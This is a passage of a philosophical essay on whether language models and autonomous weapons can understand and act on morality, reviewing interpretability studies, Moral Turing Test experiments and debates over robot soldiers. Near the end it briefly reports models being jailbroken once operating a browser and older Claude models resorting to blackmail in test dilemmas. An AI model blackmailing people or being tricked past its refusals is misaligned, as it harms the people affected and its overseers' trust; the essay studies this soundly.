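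A reader of the post objected that a thermometer also correlates with temperature and understands nothing, and that more elaborate causes can't change this. That may be right about understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say that having states with content doesn't amount to understanding language or having a mind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, complains that they have only added another description of grounding to the existing ones, and that a description of grounding isn't grounding. The distinction is correct, but on their view the training does the grounding, and the description only specifies when it has succeeded. If Cojocariu's objection worked, it would seem to count equally against any theory of how human words get their meaning.

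A more serious difficulty is that companies often rely on people to say which answers are accurate, and people make mistakes. The training may then favour states that track what the raters believe, which usually but not always agrees with the facts. The same problem arose with the identical programs trained on the labels "combatant" and "rifle". Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that a model's states may have contents that don't match any human concept. At the checkpoint, a state that matched "surrendering" in every training example might mean something nobody has a word for, and might not apply to the man with the reversed rifle.

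### Looking inside

Philosophers usually had to argue about what a machine's states might be. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how neural networks produce their outputs, can now examine some of those states. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use this research to distinguish three grades of understanding. They start from the common view that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. The last column of the table shows how the grades apply to the checkpoint.

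| Grade | What the model has formed | Example | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature for the many ways in which a thing can appear | The Golden Gate Bridge | One feature for raised hands, a white shirt on a stick and a reversed rifle |
| State of the world | Links between features that record how things happen to be, and follow changes | Michael Jordan is a basketball player | This man was fighting and has now given up |
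| Principled | A compact mechanism in place of many memorised facts | A general method of addition | The same reason protects a man who surrenders and a man too badly wounded to fight |

The evidence for the conceptual grade includes a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. They found a feature, a characteristic direction in the model's internal activity, that became active for the name of the Golden Gate Bridge, descriptions of the bridge in several languages, and pictures of it. The feature was strongest only when the text or picture was about that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

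They then set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of explaining that it had no body. The feature therefore affected what the model wrote. An examiner could run the same three checks on a possible feature for surrender. It should respond to many kinds of surrender and stay inactive when a man swings his rifle as a club, and weakening it should change the machine's verdict.

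The principled grade of understanding is easiest to see in grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Much later, after a long period of apparently useless training, it suddenly gets the new ones right. Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face with 113 hours. It was trained on about 30% of the possible sums, but it eventually represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation, so it could do sums it had never seen. The change from memorising sums to computing them closely resembles the difference between a machine that stores ten thousand verdicts and a person who knows why surrender protects a man. But clock arithmetic has an exact rule that a tiny network can find, and nobody seems to have found a comparable mechanism for a moral principle.

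Beckmann and Queloz think these findings refute the idea that language models only match superficial patterns of words. They don't claim that a model always uses its best mechanism. Memorised phrases and crude shortcuts remain in the same model, and a question may trigger any mixture of them. A model could therefore understand surrender in one conversation and rely on a shortcut in the next, which would be odd in a person.

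This evidence counts against the claim that a language model contains only statistics about which words occur together. On the view that understanding consists of connections and what one can do with them, it is also good evidence that a model has some of what understanding requires. It would not have persuaded Searle, who could in principle carry out all of a model's multiplications by hand without learning anything about bridges.

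### What a model is ready to put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which of its internal states a language model can use for many purposes. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer and each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers measured how much a small change in activity would alter the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. The resulting tool, called the J-lens, lists the words a model is disposed to use at a given point, including many it never writes.

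They gave the model the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and found "spider" in the lens, though the word appeared in neither the phrase nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken middle step, such replacements produced the answer that matched the new pattern 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model evidently used the middle step to reach its answer.

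Another experiment tested whether one pattern could serve several purposes. The researchers replaced the model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to the ones for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The lens identifies only words that are single units in the model's vocabulary, so this limit may have caused some of the failures.

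The model also used information in ways that didn't depend on these patterns. The researchers gave it eight passages and replaced the pattern for each passage's language with another. With a Spanish passage and the pattern for French, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected an inserted French sentence.

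In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compare the patterns in the lens to thoughts that people can describe and reason with, such as a plan about where to go shopping, rather than to the brain's unnoticed control of breathing. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything. The useful distinction for understanding is between a state that does one job and a state that the rest of the system can use. A gun might have a state that responds to surrender and only locks the trigger. A system that could use the same state to explain its decision, call for a medic and answer a question about a slightly different man would be much closer to having the abilities on Hills's list.

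In an experiment that connects this with behaviour, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the patterns for these words, most of the improvement disappeared. This partly answers the worry that a model's explanations may have nothing to do with its decisions, because the same patterns shaped both what the model would say and what it did. However, the researchers were studying their own company's models. A pattern for "honest" that improves behaviour may also fall well short of understanding why honesty matters.

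### Defining a rhyme and missing it

Experiments on how models use concepts give less reason to think they understand them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins by explaining why exams work for people. People usually misunderstand a concept such as the haiku in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to show that a student understands. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, the same questions are much weaker evidence that a model understands.

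"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines "potemkin understanding" as what happens when a model correctly answers the questions that would prove understanding in a person but still has the concept wrong. The name comes from the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

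The main experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Failure rate after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55, where guessing would score 1 |
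| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 |
| Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing, which is wrong half the time, would score 1. The first figure, 0.55, therefore means that about 27 or 28 answers in 100 were wrong, which is still a lot for models that had just given the right definition. When the models also had to classify a few examples correctly before being credited with understanding, their later answers were only modestly better.

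The researchers also tested whether each model's answers were consistent. A model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then had to say in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on the same doubled scale, which means its answers conflicted in about a third of cases. This suggests that its errors didn't come from a single consistent mistake, such as a student's belief in eight-syllable lines. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason before they answer, scored only 0.03 and 0.04.

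But consistency on that task didn't carry over to another. In an automated test, a model had to make up further questions on a topic, answer them, and then mark the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked this as wrong. Lower scores are better on this test, and o3-mini (0.66) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.50) both did worse than GPT-4o (0.46).

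The weakest part of the study is the comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with selected examples and did not give people the same tests. Their claim is plausible for rhymes but less so for the psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from an internet forum and experts supplied the right answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would do poorly at that task. Teachers also know students who can recite a definition but can't apply it, and explaining this doesn't require a new kind of misunderstanding.

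The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiments with 2026 models, so it is unknown how often they still fail in this way. The mixed results for the two reasoning models give reason not to assume that the problem went away by itself. A recruit who explains clearly why surrender protects a man can probably recognise the next case. Whatever the failure rates, an examiner can't assume the same of a model and needs to check its explanation against the case itself.

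### Which of Stahl's steps still hold?

Nothing since 2004 has weakened Stahl's claim that moral judgement needs information. His definition of information as data with meaning is also harmless, as long as readers remember that data can have a meaning that whatever processes them doesn't understand, just as a library building doesn't understand the information it contains.

He was probably right that nobody can write an algorithm that lists the relevant facts beforehand. But a system might still learn from examples to pick them out, as in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's reply to McDowell. If you tell a current language model only that someone pushed an old lady into the street, it can readily suggest asking why he did it and whether anything was coming.

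Stahl held that computers only process data and that picking out the relevant facts requires understanding. If a model can reliably pick out what matters in unfamiliar situations, at least one of these claims is wrong, because the model either understands the situations to some extent or manages without understanding them. Stahl can keep both claims only by showing that the models aren't reliable. The potemkin experiments provide some evidence for this, though they tested older models and included no moral cases. His forecast that no computer would soon pass a Moral Turing Test was, in effect, also a prediction that computers would not be reliable.

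The claim that computers only process data can mean two things. One is that their internal states are never about anything. The bridge feature and the Othello board are strong evidence against this, at least for anyone who accepts that function and history can give a state its meaning. The other is that computers don't understand, and here the evidence is mixed. Some models have states that unify many appearances of a thing and that they can use for many purposes, but some models in the same family can define a rhyme scheme and then fail to follow it. We would be unsure whether a person with such uneven abilities understood, and Searle would say that no such evidence could show that a computer does.

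So Stahl's conclusion doesn't hold for computers in general, though it may hold for particular ones. Most autonomous weapons in use today are not language models. Nothing he wrote needs revising for a missile that compares heat and shape with a target profile.

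## What do tests of language models show about their grasp of moral matters?

Researchers began to discuss how to test a machine's moral abilities before any machine could say much about morality. In 2000 Colin Allen and colleagues proposed the Moral Turing Test, based on a game that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to work out which is which. Allen and colleagues restricted the conversation to morality. If interrogators could not identify the machine better than chance, it would count as a moral agent by this criterion, without anyone first having to settle which moral standards are correct.

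A machine could fail this test by answering better than a person would, so Allen and colleagues also suggested a comparative version. In it, judges say only which of two sets of answers is more moral, and the machine passes if its answers are at least as good as the person's.

Stahl wrote in 2004 that a computer seemed unlikely to pass the moral Turing test "any time soon". He thought that to keep up the conversation, it would have to know what goes on inside moral agents, how people come to hold one another responsible, and which moral views their society accepts. He also doubted that every human would pass, since a good person may argue badly. But he conceded that if a computer ever passed the ordinary Turing test, there would be no good reason to think it couldn't pass the moral one.

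### Answers that people preferred and recognised

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave simplified forms of both tests to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They took ten acts from Aharoni's earlier research on moral and conventional wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Philosophy undergraduates had explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and the researchers kept the best explanation for each. They gave GPT-4 the same request with a length limit and kept its first answer.

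A sample of 286 American adults then compared the two answers to each question without knowing that a machine had written any of them. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preferences were consistent but not overwhelming. Across the ten pairs, the median participant chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author three more times than they chose the student, and as the more virtuous author just once more.

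Aharoni and colleagues then told the participants that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked them which one. Eighty percent of the participants were right more than half the time. About 70% said they noticed differences in word choice, and as many mentioned length, since GPT-4's answers were still about a quarter longer than the students'. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed this one, although nobody had told it to pretend to be human.

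In a 2025 paper, Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder standard than first-year philosophy students by comparing GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in *The New York Times*. They gave the model 50 of these dilemmas and asked 900 people to rate its advice and Appiah's. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the raters found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that they saw no difference in nuance, and that here too participants could often identify the machine's text.

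GPT-4o may have been trained on some of those columns, and the raters had no special knowledge of ethics. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with both problems. They used 20 columns the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style. Their 187 judges included people recruited online, business students, and a small panel of academics and clergy. On average, the judges found Appiah's and GPT-4's advice equally useful, but when they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The expert panel picked it 55.5% of the time, but the panel was too small to rule out an even split.

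In a second experiment, with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants saw. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% wanted it from a human. Among those who saw both pieces of advice with labels, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who saw them without labels. People's opinion of moral advice evidently depends a little on who they think wrote it, which is a good reason to hide the source in such tests.

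### Passing for a person

In the ordinary Turing test, interrogators have since picked a machine as the human more often than they picked the real person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 students and 158 people online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, 73% of the time.

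This result depended on a prompt that told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, rarely writes more than a few words and doesn't pretend to know much. When the prompt didn't include that character, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human only 36% of the time. They took ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, for the human 23% of the time, partly because some of them thought it was too rude to be an AI.

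Stahl's concession implies that GPT-4.5 should be able to pass the moral test as well. His forecast was sound, since twenty-one years is not "any time soon", but his reason for it now looks weaker. Either GPT-4.5 understands a good deal about people's moral lives, or a machine can seem human for five minutes without such understanding. The second explanation fits the conversations better, because the interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. To test for moral understanding, an interrogator would ask a witness to explain why a surrendering man should live. A four-word reply in slang would reveal almost nothing, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

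Jones and Bergen also found that interrogators were most often right when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. To pass, a model may therefore have to withhold correct answers it could give. This makes imitation a poor measure of understanding and supports Allen and colleagues' decision to add a comparative version of the test.

### Why a convincing answer isn't enough

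The results of tests that compare models with people depend on what judges respond to. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive words than Appiah did, though this accounted for only part of its advantage. Meincke and colleagues' model wrote in Appiah's style, which makes it less likely that style explains everything, but it also did less well against him than GPT-4o did in Dillion's study.

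Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that crowd workers who read quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. If so, an adviser with better moral judgement than the raters would score lower because of it. One question in Aharoni's study was which response the participant agreed with more. That is a fair way to find out what people prefer, but when most people are wrong, it favours the answer that contains the same mistake.

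Aharoni and colleagues were uneasy about their result. They mention the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", speech that aims to persuade without regard for whether it is true. If models produce this about morality, people may accept bad advice because it sounds reasonable. A model that repeats moral language from its training could satisfy many people before anyone asks it a question that the training didn't cover.

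Tests that compare a model's verdicts with people's have a similar weakness. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a machine that predicts how people answer mathematical questions. A perfect predictor would reproduce the common mistaken belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so its success would not be evidence that it could do mathematics.

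The models studied so far don't predict people's verdicts perfectly. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that ratings of 60 situations by two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, correlated highly with the average ratings given by 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. Correlation measures only whether ratings rise and fall together. If people rate three acts 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is perfect although two of the three ratings are off. The models tended to err in this way, rating bad acts as worse and good acts as better than people did.

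A more basic objection is that matching human verdicts does not amount to moral judgement. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that someone who makes a moral judgement can always step back from a rule or a desire and ask whether acting on it would be right. A machine trained to predict what people approve of cannot question its own goal in this way, and it would preserve the opinions of imperfect people at one moment in history. At various times most people have approved of keeping others in subservient roles because of their race or sex. A machine that had learned from them would have agreed, and evaluators of the time would presumably have rated it highly.

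Sparks doesn't think such machines are impossible, and his objection is stronger against a model that only predicts verdicts than against one that has also learned from people's arguments. The same societies produced texts defending slavery and texts attacking it, and a model trained on both could in principle criticise the majority view. Testing whether a particular model can do this would require a case where common opinion is wrong for reasons the model could discover, and judges who know those reasons.

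### Finding what matters among the details

Some researchers have therefore turned from verdicts to the steps that lead to them. In 2026 Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a roadmap for evaluating the moral competence of language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview that discusses the roadmap, describes moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and reach a judgement that suits the context. Haas and colleagues raise three difficulties, one of which is that a moral problem mixes several kinds of consideration, some of them not moral and some irrelevant. At the checkpoint, the range of the man's rifle is a military fact with moral consequences, while the colour of his scarf is probably irrelevant. An examiner who looks only at the verdict can't tell which considerations the model relied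 on.

*MoReBench* (2025), a set of tests by Chiu and colleagues, likewise assesses how a model reasons as well as what it concludes. Kilov and colleagues count it among recent work that has made researchers more pessimistic about models' moral competence.

Their own 2025 study added to that pessimism. They argued that most tests use short stories in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts, though picking them out is much of the work of moral judgement. They asked six models and a group of people recruited online to list the relevant features of a story, weigh them, say why each mattered, reach a conclusion, and name any further information that would help. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 assessors then compared the answers in pairs.

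The first experiment used twelve published stories, and no model did significantly worse than the people on any of the five questions. For the second, the researchers took twelve unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and mixed in irrelevant details. They reported the results as log-odds, which convert into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's list of relevant features to the person's.

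| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. That description fits the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the result for DeepSeek is small enough that it could be due to chance, given how many comparisons they made. The researchers also compared the models with only the best human answer to each story, which is a higher standard than "people" suggests. Different people answered in the second experiment, so the models' scores may have fallen partly because the human answers were better.

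The second experiment also included professional philosophers, who did no better than the other people on any question. Perhaps ordinary people are as good as philosophers at noticing what matters in everyday life. Or perhaps the assessors, who were not philosophers, couldn't recognise a better answer, which would be a problem for the whole method.

The models did well on the last question, about missing information. Four of them beat the people on it in the first experiment, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so again in the second, though it was worse at listing what mattered in the facts it had. Noticing missing information would be useful at the checkpoint, where the best response to the sensor's log is to ask how the man is holding the rifle.

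### Newer models and a different measure

A year later the same group reported a more hopeful result. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, on 1,000 short stories. They wanted to avoid human judges, who are expensive and increasingly use chatbots to fill in online surveys. They also didn't want one model to mark another, because they would first have to know that the marker could recognise what matters morally.

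The researchers solved this by comparing each model with itself. If someone adds details to a story that make no moral difference, a morally sensitive reader should still list the same relevant features. The researchers added three kinds of noise: an unrelated emotional anecdote, irrelevant details within the story, or an old conversation on another subject. They used a separate program to turn each listed feature into a vector and measured how closely it matched the nearest feature on the other list. Identical features score 1. To see what a poor match would score, they compared the lists for unrelated stories, which averaged 0.61.

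When noise was added to the stories, the eight models' lists of features scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for similarity to their lists for the clean stories. The models often named more or fewer features, but the content stayed similar. A tiny 2024 model, included as a check, scored close to the level for unrelated stories in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

The test may still miss the failures that matter most, because it averages each story's score over all the features. Suppose a model lists ten features of the scene at the checkpoint. When birdsong and a passing lorry are added to the scene, it drops the reversed rifle from its list and keeps the other nine features. If those nine score 0.9 and the rifle's nearest match scores 0.6, the average is 0.87, which looks excellent even though a gun that relied on the second list might kill the man.

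Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model could score perfectly by listing the same bland features every time, such as harm, fairness and respect. Stability alone doesn't show that the features are the right ones. They assume that the models do well on clean stories, and much of the evidence they cite for this comes from older models and the kinds of human rating discussed above.

It is hard to say whether models improved between the two studies, because the first compared models with people and the second compared each model with itself. A model that overlooked the same important fact in both versions of a story would do badly in the first study and well in the second. The newer models are much more capable in general, so they have probably improved at this too. Running the 2026 models on the twelve stories from 2025 would help to separate improvement in the models from the difference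 in method.

### Asking the same question again

Consistency is easier to test when the question stays exactly the same. In the trolley problem, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the tram's path. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, answered when researchers asked each model both questions 1,000 times.

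| Answer | GPT-4o, lever | o1-mini, lever | GPT-4o, push | o1-mini, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| No | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 19.4% |
| No clear answer | 26.1% | 0.7% | 9.2% | 7.4% |
| Refused | 1.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 33.1% |

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so some variation is normal. But GPT-4o gave opposite verdicts on the lever, which is different from being torn, because someone who is torn will usually say so each time, as GPT-4o did in about a quarter of its answers. It would be odd for a settled view of why the deaths matter to produce a clear "yes" in one conversation and a clear "no" in the next. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* raises the same concern about models' advice, which can vary in both its verdict and its reasons when someone repeats a dilemma. If a weapon's decisions varied in this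 way, whether it killed someone would depend on chance.

O1-mini answered consistently about pulling the lever in the trolley problem but not about pushing someone, so its consistency on one question was a poor guide to its consistency on another. People also treat the two cases differently, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether they should, so neither model's overall pattern of answers is clearly a mistake.

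Models from the same company also differ on other dilemmas. *Moral Machine* is a set of questions about whom a self-driving car should spare. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, most versions of GPT-4o favoured pedestrians over passengers far more strongly than people do, scoring above 0.5 where people score 0.1. They also gave about twice as much weight as people do to whether someone was obeying the law. O1-mini was nearly neutral between pedestrians and passengers, as people are, but almost always spared the larger group. A manufacturer that switched to a cheaper model from the same company could therefore unintentionally change who gets hurt.

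Wording can also affect a model's moral verdicts. Kilov and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' verdicts by rephrasing the question without changing its moral content. Those models are now very old, but the method still works as a check. An examiner could ask one copy of a model whether the soldier should fire and another copy whether he should hold fire. A model that answered "no" to both would be responding to the form of the question.

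### Which of Hills's abilities have these tests reached?

None of the researchers set out to test the six abilities that Hills associates with moral understanding, but some of their questions come close to testing them. The table again combines related abilities.

| Ability | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | None | Unknown |
| Explain in its own words | Explanations by GPT-4 and by the six models of 2024 and early 2025 | Judges rated them at least as highly as people's |
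| Go from the reason to the verdict | The six models' conclusions from features they had listed themselves | No worse than people's |
| Draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case | Irrelevant details added to stories, with eight models of 2026 | Lists of features stayed similar, but the models gave no verdicts |
| Go from the verdict to the reason, in the original case or a similar one | None | Unknown |

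The evidence that language models grasp moral matters is strongest for their ability to explain them, though the experiments on potemkin understanding are a reason not to rely on explanations alone. The evidence is weakest for new cases, where a model can't just repeat what someone else said.

Adding irrelevant details to a case tests whether the verdict stays the same when it should. A gun that always fired, or never fired, would pass this test, since birdsong would not change its response. An examiner also needs to test whether the verdict changes when a relevant detail does, as it should between the surrendering man and the man using his rifle as a club. The examiner could write such pairs of cases to test a model's grasp of any moral reason, add the same irrelevant details to both cases, and count how often the model gets both verdicts right. The test should include pairs that look alike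 but need different verdicts, and pairs that look different but need the same one.

The subject matter of the tests also limits what their results show. The stories in the 2025 study were mostly about problems between individuals, and Kilov and colleagues deliberately avoided legal and institutional questions. A model that can detect when a friend feels neglected may still miss that a soldier has stopped fighting. All these tests also supplied the facts in words, so they did not test moral perception.

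### What models say and what they do

Stahl warned that a machine could pass the Moral Turing Test and still act badly, since the judges would have only its own account of how it reasons. Kilov and colleagues similarly caution that their results concern how models reason about cases in text and don't show how the models would behave. They expect skill in moral reasoning to help models act well, if only because later training can build on it.

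Two 2024 studies that the same group cited in 2025 already provide evidence of a gap. Jain and colleagues found that models applied norms inconsistently when deciding whether to recommend calling the police. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easy to "jailbreak", or trick into complying, once they were operating a web browser. The older Claude models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas are a more dramatic example, since they would presumably have condemned blackmail if a user had asked about it.

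People have this gap too. The soldiers who said they wouldn't report a comrade for killing a civilian probably knew that they should. But the gap may have different causes in a machine, and what it implies about understanding depends on those causes.

The model may recognise that it is committing blackmail and do it anyway, in which case it would resemble a person with psychopathic traits. It may instead fail to connect the email it is drafting with what it would say about blackmail in a conversation, perhaps because nearly all its moral training was conversational. On Hills's account, this failure to handle a similar case would count directly against the model's understanding.

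An experimenter could begin to separate these by stopping the model just before it sends the email and asking what it is about to do. If it answers "blackmail" but still sends the email when allowed to continue, ignorance of the label is not the problem. If it gives that answer and deletes the draft, the question may have prompted the missing connection. Even the first result would leave some doubt, because the model might have worked out the label only when asked. The experimenter would need to look for signs of the concept in the model's internal activity before the interruption.

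For a weapon, the corresponding test would give the model control of a simulated gun and have the man walk up the road among many other people. The test would not mention ethics or ask for an explanation. The examiner would compare the model's shots with what it had said about the same scenes in conversation. A model that wrote well about surrender and then shot the man would have failed the test that matters to him, even if judges had rated its writing highly.

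## Does a machine need understanding in order to act ethically?

Suppose a machine passes that test. It guards checkpoints for ten years and fires only when a good soldier would have fired, but nobody can show that it understands surrender or anything else. Some people would still object to it. Some might expect it to go wrong eventually in a situation that nobody foresaw. Others might think that nobody deserves praise or blame for an action they don't understand. Still others might think that whoever kills an enemy owes it to him to understand what killing is. Ten good years would partly answer the first objection, but not the other two.

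### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi, who holds that information must be true, doesn't think that an agent needs a mind to be good or evil. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) say that an agent must have three properties. It must be interactive, meaning it changes in response to what happens around it; autonomous, meaning it can also change without outside prompting; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules that govern its changes. A landmine reacts to a footstep, but it isn't an agent because it does nothing unprompted and never revises its rules. Animals and organisations can be moral agents on this account, without anyone having to show that a dog has free will or that a company has feelings.

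Whether something has these properties depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. In Arkin's simulation, a helicopter has a "guilt" score that switches off its bombs after a bad strike. An observer who records only its targets and weapons sees it bomb a convoy and then stop using bombs, as though it had changed its own rules. A programmer who can also see the score finds that one fixed rule applied throughout. The helicopter is therefore adaptable, and may be an agent, at the observer's level but not at the programmer's.

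Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on features the observer chooses. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. At the checkpoint, the threshold might be zero shots at people who have surrendered. One advantage of this definition is that an engineer can check whether a machine meets it without any theory of mind. But the definition is harsh, since a single violation in ten years makes a gun evil, even if a malfunction caused it. It also doesn't determine where the threshold should be, which is the subject of much of the argument about weapons.

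Floridi and Sanders also separate morality from responsibility. A gun can be a source of evil although blaming it would be pointless, much as a dog can do something terrible without being guilty of a crime. Himma, who requires moral agents to understand the rules they follow, could answer that Floridi and Sanders have only described things that do good and harm. This dispute is partly about the word "agent". But if Floridi and Sanders are right, someone can assess what a machine does before settling whether it understands anything, and Arkin's case for robot soldiers depends on such assessments being possible.

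### Fewer crimes than soldiers

Arkin wrote in 2010 that he didn't expect any robot to be perfectly ethical in battle, but that he was convinced robots could behave more ethically than soldiers. A robot has the advantages of its sensors and its freedom from fear and anger. It can also hold its fire when unsure of a target, because it needn't protect itself.

Arkin adds that a robot working among soldiers could record and report their crimes, and that its presence might deter some of them. This is an attractive idea, but an unarmed robot could do this too. He also lists reasons why people kill civilians, such as revenge, profit and ethnic hatred, and says these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. He is probably right about revenge. But his list also includes killing civilians to help win the war, and killing them by mistake, and a badly designed machine could do either.

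One of his examples of human failings could count against him. He cites an American study of 400 soldiers in the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at the enemy although 80% had the chance. Historians have since doubted the figure. If it is roughly right, many soldiers were reluctant to kill people they could legally kill, and an army of robots would remove that reluctance along with the panic and cruelty.

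Arkin's claim is about how often soldiers and machines break the law, so evidence for it would have to come from counting violations by both in similar places, among similar people. Those places would have to include streets with wounded and surrendering people, because a machine that only hunted submarines would have few chances to break the law. Arkin had figures for soldiers from the Army's MHAT IV survey in Iraq, though the soldiers reported these themselves. He offered none for machines. He wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed, and he listed distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the unsolved problems. Later wars could in principle supply the missing figures. But as Anews points out, public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a particular attack, and nobody can credit or blame a machine for an attack without knowing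 that.

*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* argues that the survey makes Arkin's claim far more plausible than it first seems. The survey makes the standard easier to meet, but it doesn't show whether any machine meets it.

Robert Sparrow (2016) thinks that Arkin has chosen the wrong standard. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow imagines a soldier who carelessly or deliberately kills two civilians for every ten combatants. The soldier could not excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. Each soldier could have killed no civilians, so Sparrow thinks it reasonable to demand perfection from people even though they seldom achieve it. Anyone who sends out a machine that will predictably break the rules has to believe that only the final number of deaths matters.

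This is a good reply to a manufacturer who treats each death as acceptable because soldiers would have done worse. It is less convincing as advice to a government that has already decided to fight and must choose between sending soldiers and sending machines. If the government knows its troops will kill three civilians where the machines would kill two, it can't honestly expect perfection from the troops, even if it demands it, and its choice determines whether a third civilian dies.

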